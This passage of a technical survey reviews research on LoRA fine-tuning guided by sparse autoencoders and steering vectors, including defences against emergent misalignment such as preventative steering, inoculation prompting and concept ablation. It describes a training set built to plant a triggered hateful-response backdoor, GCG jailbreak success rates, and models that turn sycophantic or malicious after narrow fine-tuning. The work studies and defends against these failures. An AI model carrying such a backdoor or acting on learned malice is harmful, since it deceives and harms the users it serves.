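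The controls don't fully support that conclusion. A 33.6% drop takes a score of 0.60 to 0.40, which could easily be below the base model's score. Much of the drop may therefore come from sending tokens to the wrong specialist, which would hurt any routed model. The controls show that the router uses the SAE features. Showing that these features route better than dense activations would require training a second router on dense activations, with the same specialists and data.

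The method also reduced forgetting, the loss of performance on earlier domains when a model is trained on new ones. Forgetting fell by 13.1% on average, and by 38.3% when broad instruction-following data came before the narrower domains. Some of this reduction might come from using separate specialists, whatever the router, because training one need not change the others. The results come from a workshop paper and have not been replicated.

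### A LoRA with its own sparse features

A LoRA can also select its own directions, without an SAE. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, change the update from sBAx to

s · B TopK(ReLU(Ax))

ReLU sets negative entries of Ax to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest of the rest. In most of the Gemma experiments, A has 64 rows and k is 8, so each token uses at most 8 of 64 directions. Each row of A is a condition, and the matching column of B is the steering vector added when that condition is met.

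The sparsity makes it meaningful to study these pairs individually. In an ordinary LoRA, one can multiply A by any invertible r × r matrix M and B by its inverse, and the product stays the same:

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

The rows of A can therefore be mixed in infinitely many ways without changing the model, and no single row has a fixed meaning when the rank is above 1. With ReLU and TopK between A and B, most such mixtures would change the output. Masiak and colleagues also argue that SAE features are the wrong units for explaining fine-tuning, because SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, while the features in their method are trained directly on the task.

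One experiment tested the method on a backdoor. The training set had 10,000 ordinary instructions, plus copies of 500 of them with a trigger tag and a hateful response. The trained model was then searched for the smallest set of features that could produce the backdoor alone and whose removal stopped it on every test prompt. With adapters in nine layers of Gemma 2 2B, the median set contained 7.4% of the features, compared with 69.4% for an ordinary LoRA of the same rank. Removing these features preserved about 98% of the gain in instruction following, compared with 28% for the ordinary LoRA.

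When only one layer had adapters, taking out the set removed most of that gain even in the sparse version, so sparsity alone was not enough. The search also requires knowing the trigger in advance. Masiak and colleagues do not interpret individual features, so the method can locate a behaviour without explaining what each feature represents.

### Starting a LoRA from SAE directions

An SAE can also be used before training, to choose the directions in which a LoRA will push. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, a December preprint, do this to train models to refuse harmful requests:

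1. They run safe and unsafe responses through the model and its SAE. For each feature, they compute the absolute difference between its average activations on the two sets. A feature that averages 0.8 on safe responses and 0.1 on unsafe ones scores 0.7.
2. They keep the top 30% of features by this score and collect their decoder directions, the vectors that the SAE adds to the activation when those features are active.
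3. They use principal component analysis to find the main directions these vectors share, and turn the result into perpendicular vectors of length 1, u₁ to u_r.
4. They start the LoRA with B = 0.1 · [u₁ … u_r], where an ordinary LoRA starts with B at zero.

The output of BA lies in the space spanned by B's columns, so at first the LoRA can change the layer's output only in the chosen directions. (SAE directions describe the residual stream, so this makes sense only for matrices that write to it, such as W_O.) But training can move B's columns out of the original subspace. In the main experiments, the space they span rotated by an average of 41° to 54°, depending on the model.

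An optional extra loss reduces the rotation to between 10° and 13°. It penalises any part of the activation h outside the subspace, not just the part of the LoRA's shift outside it, so it also discourages use of the thousands of other dimensions in the model's residual stream. With this loss, the share of safe responses on Gemma 2 2B fell from 96.8% to 95.2%, and Wang, Ma and colleagues left it out of their main runs.

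They trained rank-16 LoRAs on about 11,500 conversations in which a model resisted attempts to make it misbehave, mixed with ordinary instructions. A language model rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and scores of 1 and 2 counted as safe. The table also gives average harmfulness on HEx-PHI (a separate set of 330 harmful instructions), the success of GCG attacks (which add an optimised string to the prompt), and average accuracy on five general benchmarks.

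| Model and method | Safe responses | HEx-PHI harmfulness | GCG success | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, LoRA | 87.6% | 1.46 | 24.7 | 0.362 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE start | 96.8% | 1.08 | 15.7 | 0.366 |
| Gemma 2 9B, LoRA | 92.4% | 1.54 | 20.3 | 0.350 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE start | 99.6% | 1.01 | 13.1 | 0.404 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 92.0% | 1.27 | 20.9 | 0.652 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE start | 99.2% | 1.03 | 14.0 | 0.670 |

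The SAE initialization outperforms the alternatives in every comparison, and it also beats full fine-tuning, which gave 89.2% to 92.8% safe responses. But the experiments don't show that the SAE is responsible, because the method changes both the directions in B and their initial size, and a nonzero B may learn faster. A control that started B from random perpendicular vectors of the same length would separate the two effects, but the paper's ablations don't include one.

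The results by layer also fit poorly with the explanation. Wang, Ma and colleagues report that SAE features in layers 0 to 6 of Gemma 2 2B barely separate safe from unsafe responses. Yet using layer 5 alone gave 95.4% safe responses, more than layer 10 (92.8%) and about as many as layer 20 (96.2%). Layers 10 and 20 together gave only 86.6%, slightly below ordinary LoRA. Differences this large may be due to variation between runs, which would make the main results less certain than they look.

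Their theoretical argument compares two ways of finding an r-dimensional safety subspace. A difference of means gives one vector, so it must miss the other r − 1 dimensions, while a good enough SAE can recover all r. That limitation applies to any single vector, but the argument does not cover other ways to get several directions without an SAE, such as principal component analysis of the activation differences.

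The starting directions also correspond only loosely to readable concepts. About 35% of the selected features have safety-related labels, compared with under 5% of randomly chosen ones, so the selection finds relevant features, but most of those it selects have other labels. Principal component analysis then blends the selected features, so each column of B starts as a mixture of many of them. The number of features that enter the subspace is unclear. If the top 30% refers to the whole dictionary of about 16,000, that is about 4,900 features, of which 35%, or about 1,700, would be safety-related. But the 5% figure implies that the whole dictionary has fewer than about 800 safety features, so the two percentages must refer to different sets. The preprint's results have not been replicated.

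### Fitting the model to the SAE

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) uses a LoRA to make a model work better with an SAE, rather than using an SAE to shape a LoRA. Inserting an SAE replaces an activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it. The reconstruction is imperfect, so later layers receive a slightly wrong input and the model predicts text less well. Earlier work tried to reduce this loss by training the SAE on gradients from the language model, which requires many compute-intensive backward passes. Chen and colleagues instead freeze a trained SAE and train a LoRA on the language model around it.

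They tested this with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 models, and varied the SAE's size and sparsity, the layer, the model size and the LoRA rank. The LoRA closed 30% to 55% of the gap in loss. If the loss were 2.00 without the SAE and 2.40 with it, the LoRA would bring it down to between 2.18 and 2.28. This improvement is an average, and predictions got worse on 37% of tokens.

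Chen and colleagues also found that steering with the SAE's features was more precise in the adapted model for all four features they tested, but the gains were only 0.44 to 2.50 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If the LoRA made no difference, all four features would still improve by chance about one time in sixteen. The paper, which appeared at ICML 2025, has much stronger evidence on loss than on steering.

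Steering with an SAE also doesn't require closing the loss gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) set one feature to a chosen value, compute the new reconstruction, and add back the error that the SAE made on the original activation. Everything the SAE failed to capture then passes through unchanged, so only the edited feature differs. A LoRA trained around the SAE is more useful when the reconstruction must fully replace the activation, for example when researchers want to explain a model's behaviour entirely in terms of SAE features.

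### Labels and the meaning of features

The router and the SAE-based initialization both work without feature labels. The router can learn to send inputs that activate feature 7,012 to the mathematics specialist even if nobody knows what the feature means. But the claim that people can read and check the result depends on labels, and language models wrote most of the public ones from text that activates the feature.

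SAE features with such labels steered poorly on AxBench, but Jørgensen and Hansen show that the labels were part of the problem. They matched features of a Gemma 2 model to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, and found that the selected features steered almost as well as the benchmark's reference LoRA, though usually less well than prompting. However, they kept at most 50 matches per forum and layer and screened out features with little effect on the model's output, so their result shows that some SAE features have the effects their labels describe, but not that this is typical.

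A feature can also detect a concept well without being good at causing it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) cites earlier findings that interpretable features are not all equally effective for steering. This matters more for the SAE start, which uses features as directions to push in, than for the router, which uses them only to recognise the input.

### Validity after the weights change

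An SAE trained on the base model may describe an adapted model badly. Once a LoRA acts in one layer, every later layer receives altered activations, so a router that reads them is applying its SAE to inputs unlike the SAE's training data. Running the unmodified model alongside would supply clean activations but roughly double the computation. A simpler option is to place the LoRAs only in layers after the SAE, where they can't affect the activations it receives. A LoRA initialized from SAE features works without the SAE once trained, but it may be hard to interpret because its directions may no longer match those features.

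Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, tried to measure the mismatch by training LoRAs of rank 4 to 32 on Gemma 2 9B and passing the difference between adapted and original activations through the Gemma Scope SAEs. At all six layers tested, the reconstruction error was 1.13 to 2.46 times as large as the difference itself, so a reconstruction of all zeros would have been more accurate.

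This is weak evidence that the SAEs fail on adapted models, because Gemma Scope was trained to reconstruct whole activations, and a difference between two activations is unlike its training data. Passing the adapted activation through the SAE would be a fairer test. Prasanth K also trained new SAEs on the differences and found that their features had an average cosine similarity of 0.07 with the closest Gemma Scope feature. But the closest of 16,384 random directions in a space of this size would also have a similarity of about 0.07. The low similarity could mean that LoRA adds new features, or that many entries in the new SAEs barely moved from their random starting values. The work is by a single independent researcher and has not been replicated.

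### The cost of routing

Routing requires running the SAE's encoder on every token. For Gemma 2 9B, an encoder with 16,384 features has 3,584 × 16,384 weights, or about 59 million, which is 0.6% of the model's 9.24 billion, so one encoder adds little computation. Running one in each of the 42 layers would add about 27% to the weights that the model multiplies for each token, and would take nearly 5 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per number. Both increases would grow in proportion to the number of features.

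Different tokens need different updates, so routed LoRAs also can't be merged into the weights, and the server has to keep every specialist in memory. TopKLoRA has no separate encoder, but its ReLU and TopK steps also prevent merging. Initializing from an SAE adds no overhead at generation time, because the SAE is used only before training and the result is an ordinary LoRA that can be merged.

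## Adding a steering vector while a LoRA is being trained

An SAE router reads a model's activations but does not change them. In preventative steering, the developer does change them: a steering vector for an unwanted trait stays switched on throughout training, and the developer removes it before using the model. The aim is a LoRA that learns the task in the training data without learning the trait. (Training a model on text that a steered model wrote has the opposite aim, since there the weights should absorb the vector's effect.)

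Developers might add a steering vector during training because a model can learn more from fine-tuning data than they intend. For example, models fine-tuned on wrong answers to school mathematics problems became more sycophantic, more prone to hallucination (making things up) and even malicious in unrelated conversations. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" when a narrow fault spreads into general bad behaviour like this. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed preventative steering as a remedy, along with persona vectors, which are difference-of-means vectors for character traits.

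### From a trait to a trained LoRA

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, give a full recipe for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with "evil" as the trait:

1. The model answers each of a set of questions twice, once under a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that tells it to be evil, and once under a neutral one. Another language model scores how evil each answer is, from 0 to 100. Grant and colleagues keep a pair only if the first answer scores at least 50 and the second less than 50.
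2. For each layer, they compute the persona vector v, the average activation on the evil answers minus the average on the neutral ones.
3. During fine-tuning, they add αv to the residual stream at every token, at the output of layer 20 of 28. Only the LoRA learns. It has rank 64 and covers all seven matrices in every layer.
4. After three passes through 4,681 examples, they remove v and run the model with the LoRA alone.

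A run takes about 15 minutes on one GPU. *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a news summary of the persona-vector work, mistakenly reverses the order of the subtraction in step 2. This would give a vector pointing away from the trait, and adding that vector during training would make the problem worse.

The developer also has to choose where to add the vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes picking the layer where steering has the strongest effect, while Chen and Arditi added vectors at all layers in their later experiments. If the developer adds v at only one layer, the LoRA matrices before that point can change the stream that v is added to, and the matrices after it receive the shifted stream.

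### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a single number describes how far the activations lie along v. The original model is at 0, and the training data fit best at 1. The LoRA contributes w, which starts at 0, and steering contributes a constant c. Let the loss be

½ (w + c − 1)²

Its gradient with respect to w is w + c − 1, so training moves w until it reaches 1 − c.

Without steering, c is 0 and the LoRA learns w = 1, the whole trait. With c = 0.6, the LoRA learns the remaining 0.4. With c = 1, the gradient is zero from the start, so the LoRA learns nothing along v, and the model returns to 0 when the developer removes the vector. With c = 1.5, the vector adds more of the trait than the data contain, so the LoRA learns w = −0.5. When the developer removes the vector, that model is further from the trait than it was before training.

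The data should also teach something useful, such as a new subject. If u measures progress on the subject and the loss includes the term ½(u − 1)², steering along v doesn't affect that term, and the LoRA still learns u = 1. Real traits and tasks don't separate this cleanly, and much of the experimental work is about how well they separate.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues compare the method to a vaccine. In their explanation, the vector supplies the personality change that the data would otherwise force on the weights, so the model is no longer under pressure to make that change itself. This account matches the example for values of c up to 1, but larger values also matter.

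### Trait scores and MMLU

Chen, Arditi and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some of their datasets openly display evil, sycophancy or hallucination, and others contain mistakes in one field, such as medicine or mathematics. Preventative steering reduced these traits, as did subtracting the same vector during generation after ordinary fine-tuning. Subtracting the vector also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, while preventative steering caused little or no loss. When the evil vector was added during training at a strength of 3, flawed medical answers no longer made the model evil at all.

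One reader disputed the claim about MMLU, pointing out that in the results for evil, a steering strength of 1 cuts the trait score from about 90 to 50 but also cuts MMLU from about 58% to 50%. The published figure has one panel for steering during training and another for steering after it, and the reader did not specify which one they meant. The numbers fit the panel for steering after training, whose caption describes this kind of loss. An eight-point drop would contradict the caption of the other panel.

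An independent audit also makes it unlikely that the objection applies to preventative steering. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo et al., 2026) trained three models at steering strengths from 0 to 3, and MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points in any series. It tested sycophancy and hallucination but not evil, so it doesn't fully settle the question.

MMLU mostly tests knowledge acquired before fine-tuning. To see whether steering interferes with learning something new, Chen and Arditi fine-tuned Qwen on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each turned into 20 question-answer pairs. They suspected that this would encourage hallucination, because unfamiliar facts are hard for a model to distinguish from invented ones. Fine-tuning without steering raised accuracy on the facts from 6% to 93%. They then increased the steering strength until the hallucination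 score returned to its original level of about 20 out of 100. At that level, accuracy on the new facts was 37% with steering after training and 79% with preventative steering, which also largely preserved the MMLU score.

Preventative steering therefore kept about 84% of the gain in accuracy, while steering after training kept 36%. The loss of 14 points is still substantial for a developer who wanted to teach the model the facts, though Chen and Arditi describe the side effects of preventative steering as minor.

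### Steering on data without the trait

Developers often don't know whether their data would teach a model a trait, so Chen and Arditi compared three datasets of medical questions. The first had flawed answers that teach the traits, the second had correct answers that do not, and the third had answers written by the model itself, so training on them should barely change it.

Without steering, fine-tuning on either the correct or the self-generated answers produced none of the three traits. With preventative steering, the evil score stayed at about zero, while sycophancy and hallucination fell from their low starting levels to nearly zero. MMLU hardly changed. In a smaller test with correct medical answers and the evil vector at a strength of 3, MMLU was 72.3% after fine-tuning with steering, 68.8% after fine-tuning without it, and 72.4% for the original model. Fine-tuning reduced the rate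 of medical mistakes from 12% to 4% both with and without steering, so steering did not stop the LoRA from learning the subject.

These data don't push the model towards sycophancy or hallucination, so relief from pressure doesn't easily explain why both dropped. The one-dimensional example does predict the drop. If the data fit best at 0 and steering adds c, the LoRA has to learn w = −c to cancel the vector, and that offset remains after the vector is removed. Steering on clean data therefore trains the model away from the trait, even when MMLU is unchanged and whether or not the model had too much of the trait.

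### How the vector reverses the gradient

Grant and colleagues looked for the same reversal in a real model. For each training example, they computed the gradient of the loss at layer 20, which shows how the residual stream would have to move to fit the example better, and compared its direction with v. On evil data, a better fit required moving further along v without steering, but moving back along v when the vector was added.

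Measurements of the trained models are consistent with this. After the vector was removed, the activations of the model trained with preventative steering were less far along v than the original model's, while the undefended model's were further along v.

A random vector of the same length also creates pressure on the LoRA to counteract it, but it barely changes the pull towards evil, and it protected the model less well. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the LoRA merely learns to be evil whenever an unusual vector is present. If that were true, a random vector should have protected the model about as well.

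The loss is further evidence that relief from pressure is only part of the mechanism. In the one-dimensional example, the loss before training is ½(c − 1)². It falls from 0.5 at c = 0 to zero at c = 1, then rises, and beyond c = 2 it is higher than without steering. Grant and colleagues found the same pattern: weak steering made the evil text easier to predict, strong steering made it harder, and the loss was lowest at roughly the strength where the gradient along v vanished. But protection kept improving beyond that strength, so at the higher strengths the LoRA is learning to oppose the vector. The evil score after training was 91.7 without steering, 44.5 with α = 1.5, 33.3 with α = 2 and 2.8 with α = 9.

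In the first version of the paper, Grant and colleagues also manipulated the gradient directly, without any steering. When they forced its component along v to point away from evil at every layer, the model's evil score after one pass through the evil data was 9 instead of 76. Forcing the component toward evil raised the score to 94, and gave a score of 60 even when the training data was ordinary. This is good evidence that the direction of the gradient matters, but the size of the protective effect is uncertain because the manipulation damages the model's writing. The output eventually becomes unconnected words, which the judge gives an evil score of 0.

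### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a similar defence that uses an instruction instead of a vector. The developer includes an instruction such as "be malicious" in the prompt during training and leaves it out at deployment. Both methods make the trait appear during training so that the weights don't have to learn it. Grant and colleagues asked whether the two methods work the same way.

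One difference Grant and colleagues found is that the prompts moved the gradient along v to about zero but did not reverse it. The prompts also made the evil text easier to predict, which suggests that they "explain away" the evil in the data, because an ordinary model given such an instruction would write text like this anyway. The zero gradient along v can't be the whole explanation, because when Grant and colleagues deleted only that component of the gradient, the evil score was 78, no better than the 76 without any defence.

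Steering and inoculation prompting differ most clearly in models that are already evil. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned a model to an evil score of 91.7, then continued training it on evil data. Steering at a strength of 9 lowered the final score by 88.4 points relative to training without a defence. None of their sets of inoculation prompts lowered it by more than 1.6 points, although such prompts have reduced existing traits in other researchers' experiments.

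The one-dimensional example suggests why. A model that is already evil has w = 1 and fits the data. Telling it to be evil changes little, so training has no error to correct. A steering vector still adds c, making the total 1 + c, so training has to reduce w.

They also averaged the prompts' effect on the activations at each layer and used the result as a steering vector during training. This gave an evil score of 0.7, compared with 48.9 for the prompts themselves. So even a constant vector derived from a prompt is not equivalent to the prompt, whose effect varies from token to token.

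Inoculation prompts can also suppress a trait they don't mention, which suggests another mechanism. Grant and colleagues trained a model on evil data written entirely in capital letters, using a single inoculation prompt that asked only for capitals. The model kept just 18% of the evil it would otherwise have learned. Neutral prompts and random facts gave almost no protection. The model apparently ties part of what it learns to a prompt that explains some of the data, and loses that part when the prompt is removed.

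The effect of preventative steering also depends somewhat on context. With α = 2, the evil score was 33.3 under the system prompt used in training and 4.8 under a different one, a drop of 28.5 points. The same change of prompt lowered the undefended model's score by only 6.7 points. A developer who tests a model trained this way only under a new system prompt could miss most of the remaining trait.

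### Why an evil vector protects against sycophancy

Grant and colleagues also trained on each trait's data while adding the other trait's vector. The table gives the score after training for the trait in the data.

| Vector and strength | Evil, after evil data | Sycophancy, after sycophantic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 94.1 |
| Same trait, 1.5 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Other trait, 1.5 | 87.1 | 80.6 |
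| Other trait, 3 | 84.8 | 77.4 |
| Other trait, 5 | 81.4 | 59.2 |

At a strength of 5, the evil vector protects against sycophancy about as well as the sycophancy vector does at 1.5. The sycophancy vector gives little protection against evil at any of the three strengths.

Gradients measured before training predicted this. On sycophantic data, adding the evil vector reversed the gradient along the sycophancy direction. On evil data, adding the sycophancy vector produced almost no pressure against evil. A developer could compute these gradients without a training run and use them to screen candidate vectors.

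This only partly explains the asymmetry, because it doesn't explain why the evil vector creates the right pressure on sycophantic data. Overlap between the two vectors can't account for the asymmetry on its own, since cosine similarity is symmetric. Grant and colleagues suggest that the evil vector lies in a direction that broadly suppresses several traits, while the sycophancy vector is narrower.

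The vectors' lengths may also matter. This experiment used the vectors at their original lengths, so a strength of 5 may not shift activations by the same amount for both. The scores for this comparison also don't include a random vector of matching length on the sycophantic data. That control would show how much of the drop from 94.1 to 59.2 any large disturbance would cause. Two traits are too few to tell whether the gradient test works in general.

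### Costs that MMLU does not show

The data in capital letters combine a harmful trait with a harmless style, so they also test whether a defence blocks only the trait. The table gives the evil score after training and the share of the model's letters that are capitals. When the developer uses several prompts, each training example gets one at random.

| Defence in training | Evil score | Capital letters |
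|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Vector, strength 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Vector, strength 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Vector, strength 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Vector, strength 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
| 5 prompts | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| 3 prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| 1 prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

Removing nearly all of the evil also prevents the model from learning the style. At similar evil scores, the vector preserves somewhat more of the style than the prompts do, but the trade-off is much the same. This is a more demanding test than MMLU because it measures what the LoRA was supposed to learn. It may also be unusually hard, because the evil answers in the data are exactly the ones written in capitals.

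In their audit, Tang and colleagues found less protection and a different side effect. They steered at one layer of the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Fine-tuning without steering gave trait scores of 89 to 100. Preventative steering at a strength of 3 left hallucination scores at 70 or above in every model and sycophancy scores between 28 and 76.

But the hallucination vector had a large effect on refusals. Raising its strength from 0 to 3 reduced compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench from 72.3% to 4.4% on the smaller Qwen model, from 91.2% to 6.3% on the larger one, and from 61.0% to 22.0% on Llama. Most of the drop occurred by a strength of 1.25, when hallucination was still above 96. With the sycophancy vector, changes were smaller and the safety tests gave conflicting results. On Llama, for example, compliance on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%,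 while compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest, another test of refusals, fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%.

Tang and colleagues conclude that a stable MMLU score does not show that the method leaves safety unchanged, which seems right. It is less clear whether the hallucination result is a side effect. Without steering, models trained on the hallucination data complied with far more harmful requests than those trained on the sycophantic data, so the hallucination data probably weakened refusals. The vector may only have prevented that damage, as intended. Attack rates for the original models would help to show whether steering restored refusals or made them excessive, but Tang and colleagues measured safety only in the fine-tuned models. Each of their results also comes from a single run.

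### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, seems to do the reverse. The developer finds directions that represent an unwanted concept and removes them from the activations throughout training. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, found such directions partly by comparing activations before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run. For a single direction v of length 1, the model's activation h becomes

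h − (v · h) v

CAFT removes the direction during training and stops removing it at deployment. In the one-dimensional example, removing the direction fixes the position along v at 0 whatever w is. The loss therefore has zero gradient with respect to w, and the LoRA learns nothing along v. This makes it impossible to learn the trait along the chosen direction, whereas preventative steering makes the trait unnecessary to learn.

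Chen, Arditi and colleagues instead attributed CAFT's success with evil and sycophancy to the original model's activations, which have a negative component along the vectors for these traits. If v · h is −1, the formula gives h + v, so removing the direction pushes the model towards the trait, as preventative steering does. Zero has no special meaning in the residual stream, and setting a component to zero can move the model towards or away from a trait.

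The CAFT paper acknowledges that this could happen and tests the two effects separately on a Qwen and a Mistral model. The first variant removed the direction from the activations but let the gradient through, as if a fixed vector had been added. This worked almost as well as CAFT on one model and did nothing on the other. The second variant left the activations alone and blocked only the gradient, which recovered most of the benefit on the model where the first variant had failed. So CAFT only sometimes acts like preventative steering, and the paper could not establish what determines which effect dominates.

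The one-dimensional example suggests that the first variant should work only where removing the direction moves the model far enough towards the trait. In this variant, the position stays at 0, but w still receives a gradient. If fitting the data requires a position above 0, that gradient keeps increasing w, although w has no effect during training, and the trait appears as soon as the developer stops removing the direction. If 0 is already far enough towards the trait to fit the data, the gradient does not increase w. One way to check this is to remove the direction from each model before any fine-tuning and see whether its answers become more or less misaligned.

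Other experiments give little support to blocking the gradient as a general explanation. Deleting the gradient along the evil vector did not protect Grant and colleagues' model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar result for several directions. Removing them from the activations during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, while removing the same number of random directions left 27.5% of answers misaligned. Applying the same projection to the weight gradient had no effect. These experiments use different data and block the gradient in different ways, so they don't refute the CAFT developers' result, but they show that it doesn't hold in every setting.

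A LoRA may also learn to bypass a blocked direction. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) selected a small set of internal features that control misaligned behaviour and penalised the model for strengthening them during fine-tuning. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six kinds of data, but misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers.

Preventative steering may be less exposed to this problem. Blocking a trait requires the developer to know which directions the LoRA would use. Preventative steering instead makes it unnecessary for the LoRA to learn the trait, so any vector that produces the behaviour should in principle work. Wang and colleagues' experiments with renamed cities showed that very different vectors can have the same effect.

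### A frozen LoRA in place of the vector

The temporary shift can also come from a second LoRA. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train a LoRA on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They then freeze it, attach it while a new LoRA learns the task, and discard it at the end. A random frozen LoRA of the same size gave about as little protection as none, so the protection depends on the trait the first LoRA has learned.

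They compared this method with preventative steering, CAFT and inoculation prompting in nine experiments on models from five families. Each dataset combined a trait to learn, such as answering in French, with one to avoid, such as sycophancy or emergent misalignment. On average, the frozen LoRA suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly but kept less of the wanted one than preventative steering. A version with trainable gates, which weaken the frozen LoRA on some tokens, kept as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one more. CAFT did worse than either on average.

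The confidence intervals are wide, and Riché and colleagues say the size of the improvement is uncertain. They also ran preventative steering only at strength 5. The results with capital letters show that the balance between blocking a trait and learning a style depends heavily on strength, so trying other strengths might have narrowed the gap.

In three of the nine experiments, a prompt could not bring out the trait. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in those three, as one would expect, while preventative steering worked in two of them. One of its successes was on a letter-shifting cipher that the model could not use on request. This is surprising if the vector works by supplying the behaviour, because a vector extracted with a prompt the model cannot follow should contain little of the cipher. At the strength used, the vector may have made the cipher harder to learn in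 some other way. Preventative steering failed on sycophancy in a model without instruction training, where only the frozen LoRAs had any effect.

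## Writing a steering vector into the weights

In preventative steering, the developer removes the vector once training ends. Other developers want to keep a vector's effect without the steering code. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steer2Edit* that steering interrupts the forward pass, while optimized software for running language models expects a fixed computation. An effect stored in the weights needs no special software, and it stays with the model when someone copies or publishes it. But the developer can no longer change the steering strength for each request.

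### Storing a constant vector as a bias

The most direct method is to give W_down a bias of αv, so that the MLP outputs W_down z + αv. This has the same effect as adding αv to the post-block output at every token. Llama has no biases, so a developer would have to add one to each steered layer (4,096 numbers per layer in Llama 3 8B) and use software that can load it.

A bias reproduces a steering vector exactly only if the vector is added at every token. Panickssery and colleagues add theirs only after the user's prompt. A bias would also shift the activations of the prompt tokens, which affect later tokens through attention.

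Without a bias, the shift has to come from the weight matrix. For an input z, adding the rank-1 matrix v kᵀ to W_down adds (k · z) v to the output. As with any rank-1 LoRA, this shift varies with the input. One option is k = μ/‖μ‖², where μ is the average input, so that the edit adds exactly v when z = μ. For example, if μ = (2, 0), then k = (0.5, 0), and the edit adds v at z = (2, 3), half of v at z = (1, 5), and −v at z = (−2, 1). Two methods from 2026 compute such rank-1 edits without training, and they differ mainly in how they choose k.

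### Steer2Edit

Sun and colleagues edit the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream. They divide W_O into one slice per attention head and W_down into one column per MLP neuron, and treat each piece as a separate component W_i. For every layer they compute one difference-of-means vector from the attention outputs and another from the MLP outputs. With v as the vector for the component's layer and type, and v̂ as v scaled to length 1, the edit is

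ΔW_i = λ_i v̂ k_iᵀ, where k_i = W_iᵀv / ‖W_iᵀv‖

They choose this k_i so that the edit is strongest on the inputs for which the component already writes most along v. Substituting k_i into the formula gives a simpler description:

W_i + ΔW_i = (I + c_i v̂v̂ᵀ) W_i, where c_i = λ_i / ‖W_iᵀv̂‖

The edit multiplies the part of the component's output along v by 1 + c_i and leaves the rest unchanged. If a head's output along v is 0.5 at one token and −0.2 at another, setting c_i = 1 changes these values to 1.0 and −0.4. A steering vector would add the same amount at both tokens. Steer2Edit uses the steering vector to decide what to rescale and does not store this constant shift in the weights.

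The strength λ_i depends on g_i, the cosine similarity between v and the component's output for its average input:

λ_i = sign(g_i) · max(|g_i| − ρη, 0) / (ρ(1 − η))

A larger ρ makes all the edits smaller, and a larger η concentrates them in fewer components. With ρ = 0.2 and η = 0.8, both within the ranges Sun and colleagues searched when editing attention heads in Llama 2 7B Chat, the threshold ρη is 0.16. A head with g = 0.30 gets λ = 3.5, one with g = −0.20 gets λ = −1, and one with g = 0.10 is unchanged. Both kinds of edit move the average output towards v, because heads that usually write along v write more of it, and heads that usually write against v write less against it or reverse.

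All the components of W_O in a layer share the same v̂, so their edits add up to a single rank-1 matrix. The same is true of W_down. A developer could save each sum as an ordinary rank-1 LoRA without training it.

Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three steering methods on refusing harmful requests, answering truthfully, and reasoning more briefly, with two models per task. At equal performance on unrelated tasks, Steer2Edit beat the best steering method by 17.2% on refusal, 9.8% on truthfulness, and 12.2% on the reduction in reasoning length. The edits for refusal and truthfulness were mostly in a few attention heads, while those for reasoning length were spread over many MLP neurons.

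Sun and colleagues gave Steer2Edit an advantage in the comparison by tuning its three settings in two rounds for each model and task, while applying two of the three steering methods at a single fixed layer, a third of the way through the model. Those two methods hardly shortened the reasoning. Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning length depends on too many layers for a single-layer method to control, but a poor choice of layer could also explain the result. The Halt Vector experiments below show that steering at one well-chosen layer considerably shortened the reasoning of a different reasoning model.

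### Training-free task vectors

A task vector is usually the difference between fine-tuned and original weights, so computing one requires a fine-tuning run. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, construct a substitute from a steering vector. A singular value decomposition splits the weight matrix W into input directions r₁, r₂ and so on, which are perpendicular and have length 1, each with a singular value σᵢ that measures how strongly W responds to it. The edit is

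ΔW = α v̂ qᵀ, where q = Σ sign(μ · rᵢ) σᵢ rᵢ

Here μ is again the average input, and α sets the strength of the edit. The signs make every term in q · μ positive or zero, so the edit pushes the output towards v for the average input.

For example, suppose W responds to (1, 0) with strength 3 and to (0, 1) with strength 1, and let μ = (2, −1). Then q = (3, −1) and q · μ = 7, so the average input produces a push of 7α along v. The input (1, 3) produces no push, and (0, 2) produces a push of 2α in the opposite direction.

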